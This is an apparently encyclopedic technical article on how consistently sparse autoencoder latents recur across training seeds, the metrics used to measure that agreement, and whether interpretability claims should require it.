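# Feature consistency across training runs as a requirement for interpretability claims

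## Sparse autoencoders, random seeds and the claims made from latents

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few components from a list of thousands or millions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, inspect these components, give them names such as "Arabic script" or "legal citation", and use them as evidence about what the larger model represents and does.

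Training an SAE starts from random numbers, which are fixed by an integer called the seed. Repeating the same procedure on the same data with a different seed produces a partly different list of components. Consistency is the degree to which these lists agree. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists instability across seeds among the failure modes of SAEs. Some researchers want agreement across seeds to be measured, reported and improved before anyone bases a claim on a component. Others reply that recurring across runs is neither necessary nor sufficient for a component to reflect something in the model.

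### What a sparse autoencoder computes

Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. One suspected cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space, meaning a pattern across many neurons (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*). If that is right, these directions are better units to interpret than single neurons, and an SAE is a tool for finding them.

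Take Pythia 160M, a small open language model that turns up often in this research. At a given layer, each token (a word or piece of a word) produces a vector x of 768 numbers. An SAE for that layer might have 32,768 units, called latents. The encoder holds one direction for each latent. It measures how far x points along every one of these directions and adds a bias, and then an activation function sets most of the results to zero. What remains is a list z of 32,768 activations, nearly all of them zero. A latent with a non-zero activation "fires". The decoder holds a second direction d for each latent, scales it by the latent's activation and adds everything up, along with a constant b:

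x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + b

The result x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The full set of decoder directions is the dictionary.

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) compares two common ways to keep most activations at zero. A ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty keeps every positive activation but penalises their total size, so training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations, zeroes the rest, and minimises ‖x − x̂‖² alone. The L1 penalty also shrinks all activations toward zero. TopK avoids this, and Gao and colleagues got better reconstructions from it at the same sparsity. They scaled the method to 16 million latents on GPT-4.

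An SAE is trained to reconstruct activations from a few parts, and neither formula includes a term for meaning. Researchers hope the parts will turn out to be features, which are properties or concepts that the model represents. A latent is a pair of directions that can be read directly from a trained SAE, but it takes further evidence to show whether the latent stands for a feature, and for exactly one.

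### Why two runs can end in different places

Training an SAE's encoder and decoder together makes the loss non-convex, so the result can depend on the starting point. With a convex loss, the starting point would hardly matter, because every downhill path leads to the same minimum loss. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) shows that finding the best decoder for a fixed encoder is a convex problem, and that finding the best encoder for a fixed decoder is also convex as long as the same latents keep firing on the same inputs.

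In their smallest example, a model has two features, one along each axis of a plane, and the SAE has two latents, only one of which may fire at a time. In the good solution, each latent represents one feature and the loss is zero. In a bad solution, latent 1 fires on both features and outputs their midpoint (½, ½), latent 2 never fires, and the loss is 1. Training stays stuck there because no change to the decoder alone and no small change to the encoder alone reduces the error, and latent 2 gets no correction because it never fires. Whether a run reaches this state depends on its initial weights.

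More careful training, such as restarting several times and keeping the run with the lowest loss, might avoid bad solutions of that sort, but restarts cannot solve a second problem. Tang and colleagues prove that when an SAE has more latents than the model has features, many different weight settings can reach zero loss, and some of them recover none of the true features. They tested this on synthetic data with known features, and in a case with four true directions, the SAE reached almost zero loss with learned directions that lined up with none of them. Even if the model has a fixed list of feature directions, as these results assume, a researcher cannot tell from a low loss which of the possible dictionaries the training run has produced.

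### The experiment of Paulo and Belrose

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured how large the differences are in practice, and most later work starts from their result. They released the paper as a preprint in January 2025, and a revised version (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference.

Their main SAEs use TopK and have 32,768 latents. They were trained on the output of the sixth MLP (the feedforward part of a layer) of Pythia 160M, over 8 billion tokens of the Pile, Pythia's own training data. Every SAE was trained on the same data in the same order and only the seed differed, so any difference between the dictionaries comes from the initial weights. The shared data order probably makes latents easier to match, as Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) note in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature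 Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, where they also kept the order fixed.

Latents have no natural order, so latent 17 in one SAE need not correspond to latent 17 in another. Shuffling the latents of a trained SAE, encoder and decoder together, reorders its weights without changing the function it computes. Paulo and Belrose therefore paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average similarity. They counted a latent as shared when matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

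Most pairs either matched closely or had little in common, with relatively few in between. By the count above, the two runs shared 42% of their latents, so about 19,000 of the 32,768 latents in one run had no counterpart in the other.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs and compared all nine. About 35% of the latents in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. A fair number of latents missing from one particular run therefore did appear in another, so the preprint's remark that close to 60% of learned features "can be seed dependent" was perhaps premature. The conference version omits it. The share of latents unique to a single run fell slowly as runs were added. If every run drew its latents from one finite list, that share should approach zero with enough runs, but a curve that levels off above zero fitted the data significantly better than one that does not.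 However, nine runs are a limited basis for that extrapolation.

Overlap was lower on a larger model, Llama 3 8B, where two SAEs with 131,000 latents shared only 30% of them. Within Pythia 160M, overlap fell as the SAE got wider and as k increased, and rose with longer training. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, which fits earlier reports of over 90% agreement between smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between runs to the non-convex loss. They suggest that jumps in the TopK function may make them worse, because a latent that drops from k-th place to the next goes straight to zero.

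These percentages do not transfer to other SAEs. EleutherAI, the research group to which both authors belong, had put out an earlier write-up of the work that gives 53% for two runs of what looks like the same setup, and it reaches the 35% figure after three runs instead of nine. The paper does not explain the change. Results from other groups are spread much more widely:

- Lim and colleagues trained three TopK SAEs at each of three sparsity levels on Pythia-70m. About 64% of latents had a match in both other runs at k = 64 and 56% at k = 128, but only 3% at k = 256, where most latents had all but stopped firing.
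- With 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the average latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Few latents sat near that average. Most recurred almost always, and a smaller group almost never.
- At the bottom, *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) reports that fewer than 4% of latents had a unique close match under another seed.

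All of them use a cosine similarity threshold of 0.7, so the threshold alone cannot explain the spread. Training length may explain some of it. In the Pythia-70m runs, among latents that matched in both other runs or in neither, the share that was stable (matched in both) was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

Some unmatched latents are probably meaningless, but Paulo and Belrose found many that were interpretable. They had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a short explanation of each latent from 40 text samples, then use the explanation to guess which of 200 new passages made the latent fire. Half of the passages did, so random guessing would score 0.5, and the average score was 0.72. Latents that recurred in more runs scored better on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one run also scored well.

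In one pair from Paulo and Belrose's table, the first run's latent is for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scores 0.865. Its assigned partner in the second run fires on single characters or small groups of characters inside longer words, often in a foreign language, and its explanation scores 0.56. The cosine similarity between the two latents is 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this pair because the first explanation was good and the second poor, so it can't be used to estimate how common such cases are. It does show that a specific latent that a person can understand can have no close counterpart in another run.

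Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are best seen as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", and not as an exhaustive and universal list of what the model truly uses. Their evidence supports one part of this conclusion better than the other. Each run contains sensible latents that the other lacks, which is almost enough by itself to show that the list is not exhaustive. But disagreement between runs does not show that the latents are not what the model truly uses, because the model may have a definite set of features and each run may find a different part of it. Deciding between these readings requires comparing the latents with the model, whereas Paulo and Belrose compared dictionaries with each other.

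### Three things people mean by faithfulness

Faithfulness is the usual word for how well a latent, or its description, reflects what the model represents and computes. Researchers test at least three different things under that name, and an SAE can pass one test and fail another.

One is reconstruction, which is tested by replacing the model's activations at some layer with the SAE's version and measuring how much the model's predictions suffer. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) use the word in this sense in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* They derive an upper bound on the original model's expected loss from measurements on the patched model, and the SAE passes if the bound is lower than the loss of a predictor that gives every token equal probability. That is a low bar for a language model, and they say their framework does not address whether any individual latent is interpretable or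 has a causal role. How good a reconstruction looks also depends a good deal on the measure. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 autoencoder scores 98.2% on a common scale where zero corresponds to removing the layer's activations entirely. By another of their measures, GPT-4 with the same autoencoder inserted predicts text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

Another kind of claim describes what a latent represents. The standard way to check such a description is the guessing test that Paulo and Belrose ran, but it can give high scores to descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a latent that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that covers every "stop" still scores well, because the scoring method gave far more weight to coverage than to precision. A deeper problem is that even a correct description of a latent may not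 be a discovery about the model. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work by Heap and colleagues, who trained SAEs on transformers with random weights and still got plausible explanations. Those transformers had not learned any concepts, so the patterns in the explanations most likely came from the input text.

The most demanding sense is use, meaning whether the model's later computation depends on what the latent picks out. Bricken and colleagues saw the need for a separate test here, because an SAE trains only on activations and could in principle pick up structure in the text that the model doesn't use. The test is to remove a latent's contribution, or force the latent to a high value, and watch the output. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs whose latents can be checked against known features, reports that up to 77% of the apparently recovered features were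 causally inert in a poor SAE and 9% in an excellent one. Some of the inert latents had a cosine similarity of about 1.000 with the feature they matched.

Most safety purposes depend on whether the model uses a latent. This is also the property that takes the most work to test, one latent at a time, so it is tempting to rely on a good reconstruction score or a good explanation instead.

### Direction, identity and inventory claims

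Researchers need different things from an SAE depending on what they claim about the model. It helps to distinguish three kinds of claim.

A direction claim is that one direction in activation space responds to something, or that intervening on it changes the model's behaviour. For example, Bricken and colleagues studied an Arabic-script latent. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires, and 98% of those on which it fires strongly. When they subtracted the latent's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they held the latent at its maximum while the model generated text, the samples changed in line with the label. These measurements all concern one latent in one dictionary.

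An identity claim goes further, holding that the latent is the model's own unit for a concept rather than one of several possible ways to describe what the model does. "This is the model's Arabic feature" would be an identity claim, and it is harder to support. The latent does not fire on some instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", and a different latent fires on exactly those instances. Another fires on the first half of characters that the model reads in two pieces. The model might have one unit for Arabic script, several, or some other arrangement that the SAE has divided in its own way. Bricken and colleagues said they were agnostic on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They leaned slightly toward the former because they found a very similar latent (activations correlated at 0.91) in a second transformer with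 a different seed. That result compares two language models, each with its own SAE, which is a different test from retraining the SAE on the same model.

An inventory claim concerns the whole set of features, for example that the list is complete or that some feature is absent from it. Much of the early hope for safety involved claims of this type. Paulo and Belrose quote Elhage and colleagues on the aim to "identify and enumerate over all features in a model", and Olah on the idea that such a list might let people check that "a model will never lie". Someone who searches a dictionary for latents about deception, finds none, and concludes that the model has no such feature is making an inventory claim. The Supreme Court pair illustrates the risk. A researcher who had only the second run and searched it for a latent on country names in case citations might well have found none, although the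 first run, on the same model and data, contained one with a good explanation.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the field should prioritize consistency in SAEs generally. But a claim about one tested direction depends on the dictionary far less than a claim that the dictionary is missing nothing, and a general requirement would apply equally to both. This leaves open which of these claims needs agreement across seeds.

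## How agreement between two dictionaries is defined and measured

Whether a claim needs agreement across seeds depends partly on what counts as agreement, which researchers measure in several ways. Some average similarity over whole dictionaries, others count the latents that have a close match in the other dictionary, and a few recent papers compare how matched latents affect the model. These scores can differ a lot on the same pair of dictionaries.

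### The same directions, up to order and scale

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use a strict definition that they call strong feature consistency. Write the first run's dictionary as a matrix A and the second run's as A′, with one decoder direction per column. The two are strongly consistent if

A′ = APD

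Here P is a permutation matrix, which reorders the columns, and D is a diagonal matrix with no zeros on its diagonal, which scales each column separately. So the two dictionaries contain the same directions, possibly in a different order and with different lengths. Neither difference affects the reconstruction, because latents have no natural order and an SAE can double the length of a decoder direction and halve the latent's activation without changing its output. It is harder to justify allowing negative entries in D, which reverse a direction.

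Dictionaries from real training runs meet this definition only approximately. To measure how close they come, Song and colleagues borrow the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) from independent component analysis, a statistical method for separating mixed signals:

MCC(A, B) = (1/n) · max over M of Σ |⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩| / (‖aᵢ‖ ‖bⱼ‖), summed over the pairs (i, j) in M

The vectors aᵢ and bⱼ are columns of the two dictionaries. Dividing their inner product ⟨aᵢ, bⱼ⟩ by the product of their lengths gives the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions. The vertical bars drop the sign. M is a one-to-one pairing of latents, and the maximum is the highest total over all such pairings. Dividing it by n, the size of the smaller dictionary, gives the average per pair.

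Ten latents already allow 3,628,800 pairings, so trying every pairing is impractical for large dictionaries. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing in time that grows with the cube of the number of latents. It took a few hours on an ordinary multi-core processor for 65,536 latents, the largest case Song and colleagues ran.

The formula gives the pairwise score, PW-MCC, when applied to two learned dictionaries of equal size, and GT-MCC when applied to one learned dictionary and the true one. GT-MCC can be computed only with synthetic data where researchers chose the true features. It can also leave out part of a dictionary. For example, if an SAE has 160 latents and the data have 80 true features, n is 80, and the score excludes half of the latents.

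### Counting latents instead of averaging them

Paulo and Belrose report a shared fraction of 42%. They count a latent as shared if encoder matching and decoder matching pair it with the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less. Unlike Song and colleagues, they keep the sign of the cosine.

Another method takes less compute. It matches each latent to its nearest neighbour in the other dictionary, even if another latent already has the same neighbour. The average cosine similarity between latents and their nearest neighbours is called the mean maximum cosine similarity. Letting latents share a neighbour seems to make little difference. Paulo and Belrose got essentially the same shared fraction either way, and when Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two methods, the sets of matched latents overlapped by about 98%.

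Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest neighbours because they want a score for each latent and have many runs to compare. Their reappearance rate for latent i is

p̂ᵢ = (number of other runs with a latent whose cosine with latent i is at least 0.7) / N

where N is the number of other runs, 95 in their main experiment. They call a latent stable if its rate is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. With 95 other runs, that means a match in at least 91 of them or in at most four.

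Lim and colleagues used these labels too, but with only two other runs in their main experiments. With two other runs, a latent that reappears in 70% of runs would be labeled stable 49% of the time and unstable 9% of the time. With 95, it would almost certainly get neither label. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setup, 38% of latents fall between the two labels. Estimating a mean PW-MCC takes far fewer runs, and Song and colleagues found two or three sufficient. With three runs, though, the reappearance rate of any single latent can only be 0, ½ or 1.

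### Ten latents, three results

A small example shows how far an average and a count can differ. Suppose two dictionaries each have ten latents, every cosine is positive, and the encoder directions agree exactly as well as the decoder directions.

| Cosines of the ten matched pairs | PW-MCC | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|
| seven at 0.98, three at 0.35 | 0.79 | 70% |
| ten at 0.79 | 0.79 | 100% |
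| ten at 0.69 | 0.69 | 0% |

The top two rows have the same PW-MCC even though their latents match differently. In the first row, seven latents recur almost exactly and three are lost. In the second, all ten have only rough counterparts. Between the second and third rows, PW-MCC drops by 0.10, but the shared fraction goes from 1 to 0 because all ten pairs fall below the threshold.

Reporting more of the distribution would avoid most of this confusion. *PhysSAE* (2026), which applies SAEs to neural networks that solve physics equations, gives the mean matched cosine together with the shares above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. In the example, those shares would be 70% at all three thresholds for the top row, and 100%, 0% and 0% for the row below.

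The same problem affects the two best-known numbers in the debate. Song and colleagues reached a PW-MCC of about 0.80 with TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M, and they offer it as an answer to the scepticism that followed Paulo and Belrose's results, which include a 30% shared fraction on Llama 3 8B. The two numbers cannot be compared directly, because 0.80 is an average cosine over all pairs and 30% is the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.7. If 30% of pairs reach 0.7, the average can lie anywhere from 0.21 to just under 0.79. An average of 0.80 guarantees only that a third of the pairs reach 0.7.

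Song and colleagues also found that about 83% of the matched pairs from two TopK SAEs had a cosine similarity above 0.58. The share above 0.7 in their dictionaries is therefore between a third and 83%, before any check on the encoders. Agreement was probably higher than in the Llama SAEs, but it isn't possible to tell how much higher from these figures, and the two experiments also differ in model, dictionary size and training length.

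### Opposite directions and chance matches

PW-MCC treats a cosine of −0.98 as a match of 0.98. This does no harm in Song and colleagues' proof, because the encoder there can return negative activations, and a reversed direction with a negative activation contributes the same vector. In ReLU SAEs, and in TopK SAEs as researchers usually train them, activations are never negative, so two latents with opposite directions push the reconstruction in opposite ways and generally fire on different inputs.

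*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* shows how ignoring the sign of the cosine can produce a false match, although it compares latents with known features rather than with another dictionary's latents. The small model in that audit stored two features along one line, pointing in opposite directions, and the SAE learned a single latent for the line. When the sign was ignored, this latent matched both features almost perfectly, with a cosine of 0.9997 for one of them. But it fired on every sample of the feature it pointed towards and on none of the 500 samples of the other. Keeping the sign prevents this false match and requires no extra computation.

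Random dictionaries also score above zero because matching picks the best available partners. In d dimensions, the cosine of two random directions typically has a magnitude of around 1/√d, or 0.036 for the 768 dimensions of Pythia 160M. The largest of n such cosines is roughly √(2 ln n / d), which gives about 0.16 for 16,384 latents and is, if anything, a slight overestimate. A PW-MCC of 0.80 in this setting is therefore well above chance. For 131,000 latents in the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 3 8B, the chance level is only about 0.08.

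The chance level is higher in small spaces. The first synthetic test of Song and colleagues has 16 true features in 8 dimensions. The formula is too crude there, but a direct estimate puts the chance level at about 0.6. Their TopK SAEs reached a GT-MCC of 0.97, far above chance. Their ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reached 0.63, which looks like partial recovery but is close to what random directions would score. Similarity thresholds are also easier to pass by chance in small spaces. With the sign ignored, over 40% of random directions in 8 dimensions would have a match above 0.7 among 16 candidates, while practically none would in 768 dimensions.

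*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* recommends reporting every agreement score next to the score of random dictionaries. In its experiments with little training compute, reconstruction could appear to have converged while decoder similarity was still within 1.5% of the random level.

The random baseline should be matched in the same way as the real score. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) reports a mean decoder cosine of 0.724 across seeds and a random baseline of 0.034. The real score uses partners chosen for their similarity, while the baseline draws them at random, so part of the gap comes from the matching itself. A fair baseline would be higher than 0.034, though 0.724 may still be far above it.

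The cosine between two latents' decoder directions can also be low even when both latents stand for the same feature. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies dictionaries in which most entries of every decoder direction are fixed at zero. If a direction has 7 non-zero entries out of 512, its cosine with a direction spread evenly over all 512 cannot exceed √(7/512), or about 0.12. The paper therefore also compares which inputs make the latents fire.

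### Matching by what latents do

All of these scores compare weights, but two latents with the same decoder direction can still respond to different inputs if their encoders differ. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matched latents by their effect on two models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors. Each of the three main settings had five SAEs that differed only in seed.

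Li removed one latent's contribution at some layer, ran the rest of the network, and recorded the change in the output. Li then did the same with the latent's match from another seed, paired by decoder cosine. A pair passes if the difference between the two changes is at most half the size of the first change, which is a relative squared error of at most 0.25.

The pass rate was 12%, 41% and 70% in the three settings, with 2,560 pairs in each. It was zero when Li shuffled the matches among trained latents, and also when the second SAE had random decoder directions. Li also copied the SAEs and reassigned the encoders among the latents, leaving the decoders unchanged. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, which is perfect agreement under PW-MCC, but none of the 640 pairs passed.

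A formula in the paper shows what has to agree. At the layer where the edit happens, before the rest of the network runs, the error of a pair is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all image patches, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. If all three are 1, the error is zero. If two latents fire identically but their decoder cosine is 0.7, the error is 1 + 1 − 1.4 = 0.6, and even the most favourable r only brings it down to 0.51. To get under 0.25, the product cρ has to be at least 0.87.

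By this standard, the usual threshold of 0.7 is lenient. In the hardest setting, 208 of the 512 pairs with both encoder and decoder cosines above 0.7 failed Li's test. But every pair that passed the test in the three settings had both cosines above 0.7. A criterion close to Paulo and Belrose's therefore accepted all the pairs of latents that did the same job, but also many that did not.

Running the rest of the network for every latent takes a lot of compute. Li found that predicting the outcome from the error at the edited layer was wrong for at most 1.3% of pairs. A rule based on the two cosines, which required a decoder cosine of 0.96, was wrong for at most 3.4%. A few of the wrong predictions reflect real differences between the edited layer and the output. One pair had an error of 0.18 at the edited layer and 0.45 at the output, and the disagreement persisted on images that Li had not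 used before.

Splitting, where the second SAE represents one latent with several, does not seem to explain many of the failures. When Li allowed for it by fitting a weighted combination of all the latents in the second SAE, the number of passes in the easiest setting rose only from 1,790 to 1,852. His SAEs are small ReLU models trained on 4,000 images, so the pass rates may not carry over to language models, where such cross-seed tests are only starting. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a benchmark, anonymous and under review at the time, that tests matches across seeds by removing latents and by substituting one for another. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) uses substitution on GPT-2 and Gemma 2, but between layers of one model.

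Comparing weights may be good enough for ranking SAE designs. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched latents once by decoder cosine and once by how strongly they fired on 50,000 images, and both methods ranked the designs in the same order. (That paper uses "MCC" for the correlation between activations, which is a different score.) A researcher who wants to know whether one particular latent has a counterpart that behaves the same way needs to compare activations, which is a more direct test.

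### Rare latents and dead latents

An average over a dictionary barely reflects latents that seldom fire. Song and colleagues grouped the matched latents of two TopK SAEs by frequency. The 33 most frequent had an average cosine of 0.96, while the 127 rarest, which fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens, averaged 0.51. Those 127 make up under 1% of the dictionary, so if their cosines all fell to zero, PW-MCC would drop by only about 0.004, too little to notice. Yet they may be the latents that matter to a safety researcher looking for a rare behaviour.

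How often a latent fires only partly predicts whether it has a counterpart in another run. Paulo and Belrose found that the rarest latents tended to have no counterpart, but a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than those that recurred in every run. Breaking the agreement score down by frequency therefore helps, but a claim about a particular latent still requires checking whether that latent has a match.

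The shared fraction depends on whether dead latents, which never fire, are included in the total. Suppose two of the three unmatched latents in the top row of the ten-latent example are dead. Leaving them out raises the shared fraction from seven in ten to seven in eight, or 88%, without any change in the SAEs. Lim and colleagues divide by all latents unless they note otherwise. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) counts a latent as alive only if its own encoder and decoder directions have a cosine above 0.1, which excludes collapsed latents but also a few that are just unusual.

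### Changes other than the seed

All of these scores can compare any two dictionaries, but they measure seed variance only if the dictionaries differ in nothing but the seed. Song and colleagues hold the data, the model and the SAE settings fixed, and note that changing any of these might affect the latents too. Studies can also differ in what the seed changes. Gerasimov and colleagues, like Paulo and Belrose, kept the data order fixed, and a seed that also reshuffled the data would test another source of variation.

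*ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) compared 60 vision SAEs across five base models and found that the base model accounted for most of the variance in SAE quality. This result concerns quality scores, not matching, but it is a reason not to attribute a difference between SAEs on two models to the seed.

The opposite mistake is to treat runs as independent when they share a seed. Gemma Scope is a widely used public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose learned from the DeepMind team that every SAE in the collection started from the same seed. Balagansky and colleagues had used the Hungarian algorithm to match Gemma Scope latents between neighbouring layers, with good results. Paulo and Belrose think those results likely depend on the shared seed, presumably because SAEs that start from the same random directions can stay partly similar through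 training. Agreement within Gemma Scope is therefore poor evidence that independently initialised SAEs would agree.

Pairs that share a dictionary are not independent. Nine dictionaries give 36 pairs, and each dictionary appears in eight of them, so a margin of error that treats the pairs as 36 independent observations will usually be too small.

Finally, the tests are noisy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin reran the metrics of SAEBench, the most widely used test suite for SAEs, on a fixed SAE with new random seeds for the test. Two metrics, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, did badly enough on this and other checks that he advises against using them. The rest were noisier than researchers tend to assume, and even the most reliable one could not easily distinguish variants of the same SAE design. If two SAEs trained with different seeds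 get different SAEBench scores, some of the gap may come from the benchmark. Similar scores are also weak evidence that the two SAEs are alike, because a test this noisy can miss a real difference.

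## The argument that consistency should be reported and required

Song and colleagues make the fullest case for checking whether training runs agree. They first published it as a position paper in May 2025, and a revised version appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing. Their argument has five steps:

1. Other researchers should be able to reproduce a finding, and they often can't if every training run produces different latents.
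2. Naming latents is a lot of work, and researchers can reuse the names on a new SAE only if its latents match the old ones.
3. Steering (pushing a model's activations along a latent's direction), unlearning (using latents to remove knowledge) and circuit analysis (tracing how latents affect one another) already rely on latents that stay the same across runs, though researchers rarely check that they do.
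4. High consistency is achievable with the right kind of SAE and the right training.
5. So the field should measure consistency and make it a priority.

The conclusion can mean three things: researchers could report a consistency score next to their other results, optimise for it when they choose or design an SAE, or reject claims about latents that come without it. Reporting needs the least support, because readers would have even more reason to want the score if runs disagreed badly and nobody could fix it. The other two depend on high consistency being achievable, since nobody can optimise a score they can't improve, and a standard that no SAE meets would rule out all work with latents.

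### Reproducing findings and reusing labels

Song and colleagues argue that explanations of latents and circuits become hard to replicate if the dictionaries they are built from differ from run to run. How serious the problem is depends on what a second team tries to repeat. If the first team publishes its SAE's weights, anyone can load them, rerun the interventions and get the same results. The seed matters when the second team trains its own SAE from the published recipe and looks for the latent that the first team described. In Paulo and Belrose's main experiment, that search would have failed for more than half of the latents.

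The failed search does not refute a direction claim, such as the one about Arabic script, but it does weaken an inventory claim, because the next run returns a different list of features.

The argument from reusable labels is that consistency saves work. In the preprint, Song and colleagues point out that without it, researchers have to identify and label latents again for each new SAE. This is true, but it affects fewer people than it seems to. Researchers who download a shared SAE get its labels too, and can use them even if a second seed would have produced different latents. Researchers who train a new SAE usually change something besides the seed, such as the width, the layer or the model. PW-MCC holds all of these fixed, so a high score doesn't show that the labels would carry over to the new SAE.

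The preprint also considers SAEs trained on private data, where outsiders can see the dictionary and the explanations but not the text behind them. A latent that appears in several runs is less likely to be an accident of one initialisation, so agreement makes the explanations more credible. PW-MCC needs only the decoder weights, so if the owner releases two dictionaries, anyone can compute the score without seeing the data. But the score can't confirm that an explanation is right, because that requires seeing which text activates the latent. The ACL version drops private data from its list of reasons.

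### Methods that take stable latents for granted

Some methods need latents that match across dictionaries. Song and colleagues give the example of feature stitching, which compares or combines latents from different SAEs. They also mention the goal of finding a model's canonical units, a unique and complete set of parts that do not divide further. If two runs give different sets, at most one can be canonical, so this goal requires consistency almost by definition.

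They extend the point to steering, unlearning, bias removal and ablation, where it is weaker. Someone who steers a model takes a direction from one dictionary, adds it to the activations and looks at the output. If the output changes as intended, the direction works, even if another run has no similar latent. The preprint says the reliability of such applications is "severely compromised" if the latents are unstable. The ACL version says only that severe inconsistency can compromise it.

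The choice of seed matters when a paper recommends a method for general use. Suppose a team reports that SAE-based unlearning removes a topic with few side effects. With another seed, the dictionary might have no good latent for that topic, and the method might do worse. The team should therefore repeat the unlearning test on several SAEs trained with different seeds. PW-MCC would be a poor substitute for this test, because two dictionaries could differ in most of their latents and still both contain a usable one for the topic.

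Circuit analysis falls in between. When the nodes of a circuit diagram are latents, a second dictionary training run can change the nodes, and therefore the explanation, even though the model's behaviour stays the same. Intervening on one node tests only that node, not the choice of nodes, which still came from a single run.

### How high the scores go

To show that high consistency is achievable, Song and colleagues proved that TopK SAEs must agree under idealised conditions and confirmed this on small synthetic data. They then trained seven kinds of SAE on two language models, with 16,384 latents each on Pythia 160M and 65,536 each on the larger Gemma-2-2B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of activations from the residual stream, which is the running sum that each layer of a transformer adds to. The scores below are mean PW-MCCs, from three seeds on Pythia and two on Gemma.

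| SAE variant | How it keeps most latents silent | Pythia 160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | keeps the k largest activations for each token | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | keeps the largest activations in a whole batch of tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | decides separately whether a latent fires and how strongly | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | BatchTopK with smaller dictionaries nested in the full one | 0.63 | 0.58 |
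| P-Anneal | uses a penalty that changes shape during training | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | learns a firing threshold for each latent | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| Standard | uses ReLU with an L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

These scores are best cases, because Song and colleagues tried six sparsity settings for each variant and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC. That is a reasonable way to find out whether high consistency is possible, but it provides little evidence about the SAEs that people actually use. On Pythia, TopK did best at k = 20, which was the smallest k tested and is below the range of 32 to 150 that Barez and colleagues say researchers commonly report. Five of the seven variants did best on Pythia at the sparsest setting tested, so even sparser SAEs might score higher, and the ranking might change. On Gemma, TopK did best at k = 80, well inside the tested range of 20 to 640.

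TopK ranks first on both models, but the rest of the order is less settled. JumpReLU is near the bottom on Pythia and second on Gemma. Gated SAEs, which use a sparsity penalty, beat Matryoshka SAEs on both models. These results don't quite fit Song and colleagues' summary of the Gemma results, in which they write that variants with a target number of active latents consistently beat those with a sparsity penalty.

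The score of 0.82 also averages over latents that differ a lot in how well they recur. The rarest latents average 0.51 and the most frequent average 0.96, but both groups are tiny. About 10,000 latents, well over half of the dictionary, fire between 54 and 1,200 times per million tokens and average 0.84. Another 2,500 fire between 2.4 and 54 times per million tokens and average 0.74, with a standard deviation of 0.30, so a good number of them must have no close counterpart. High consistency is therefore achievable for common latents in this setting, but much less so for rare ones.

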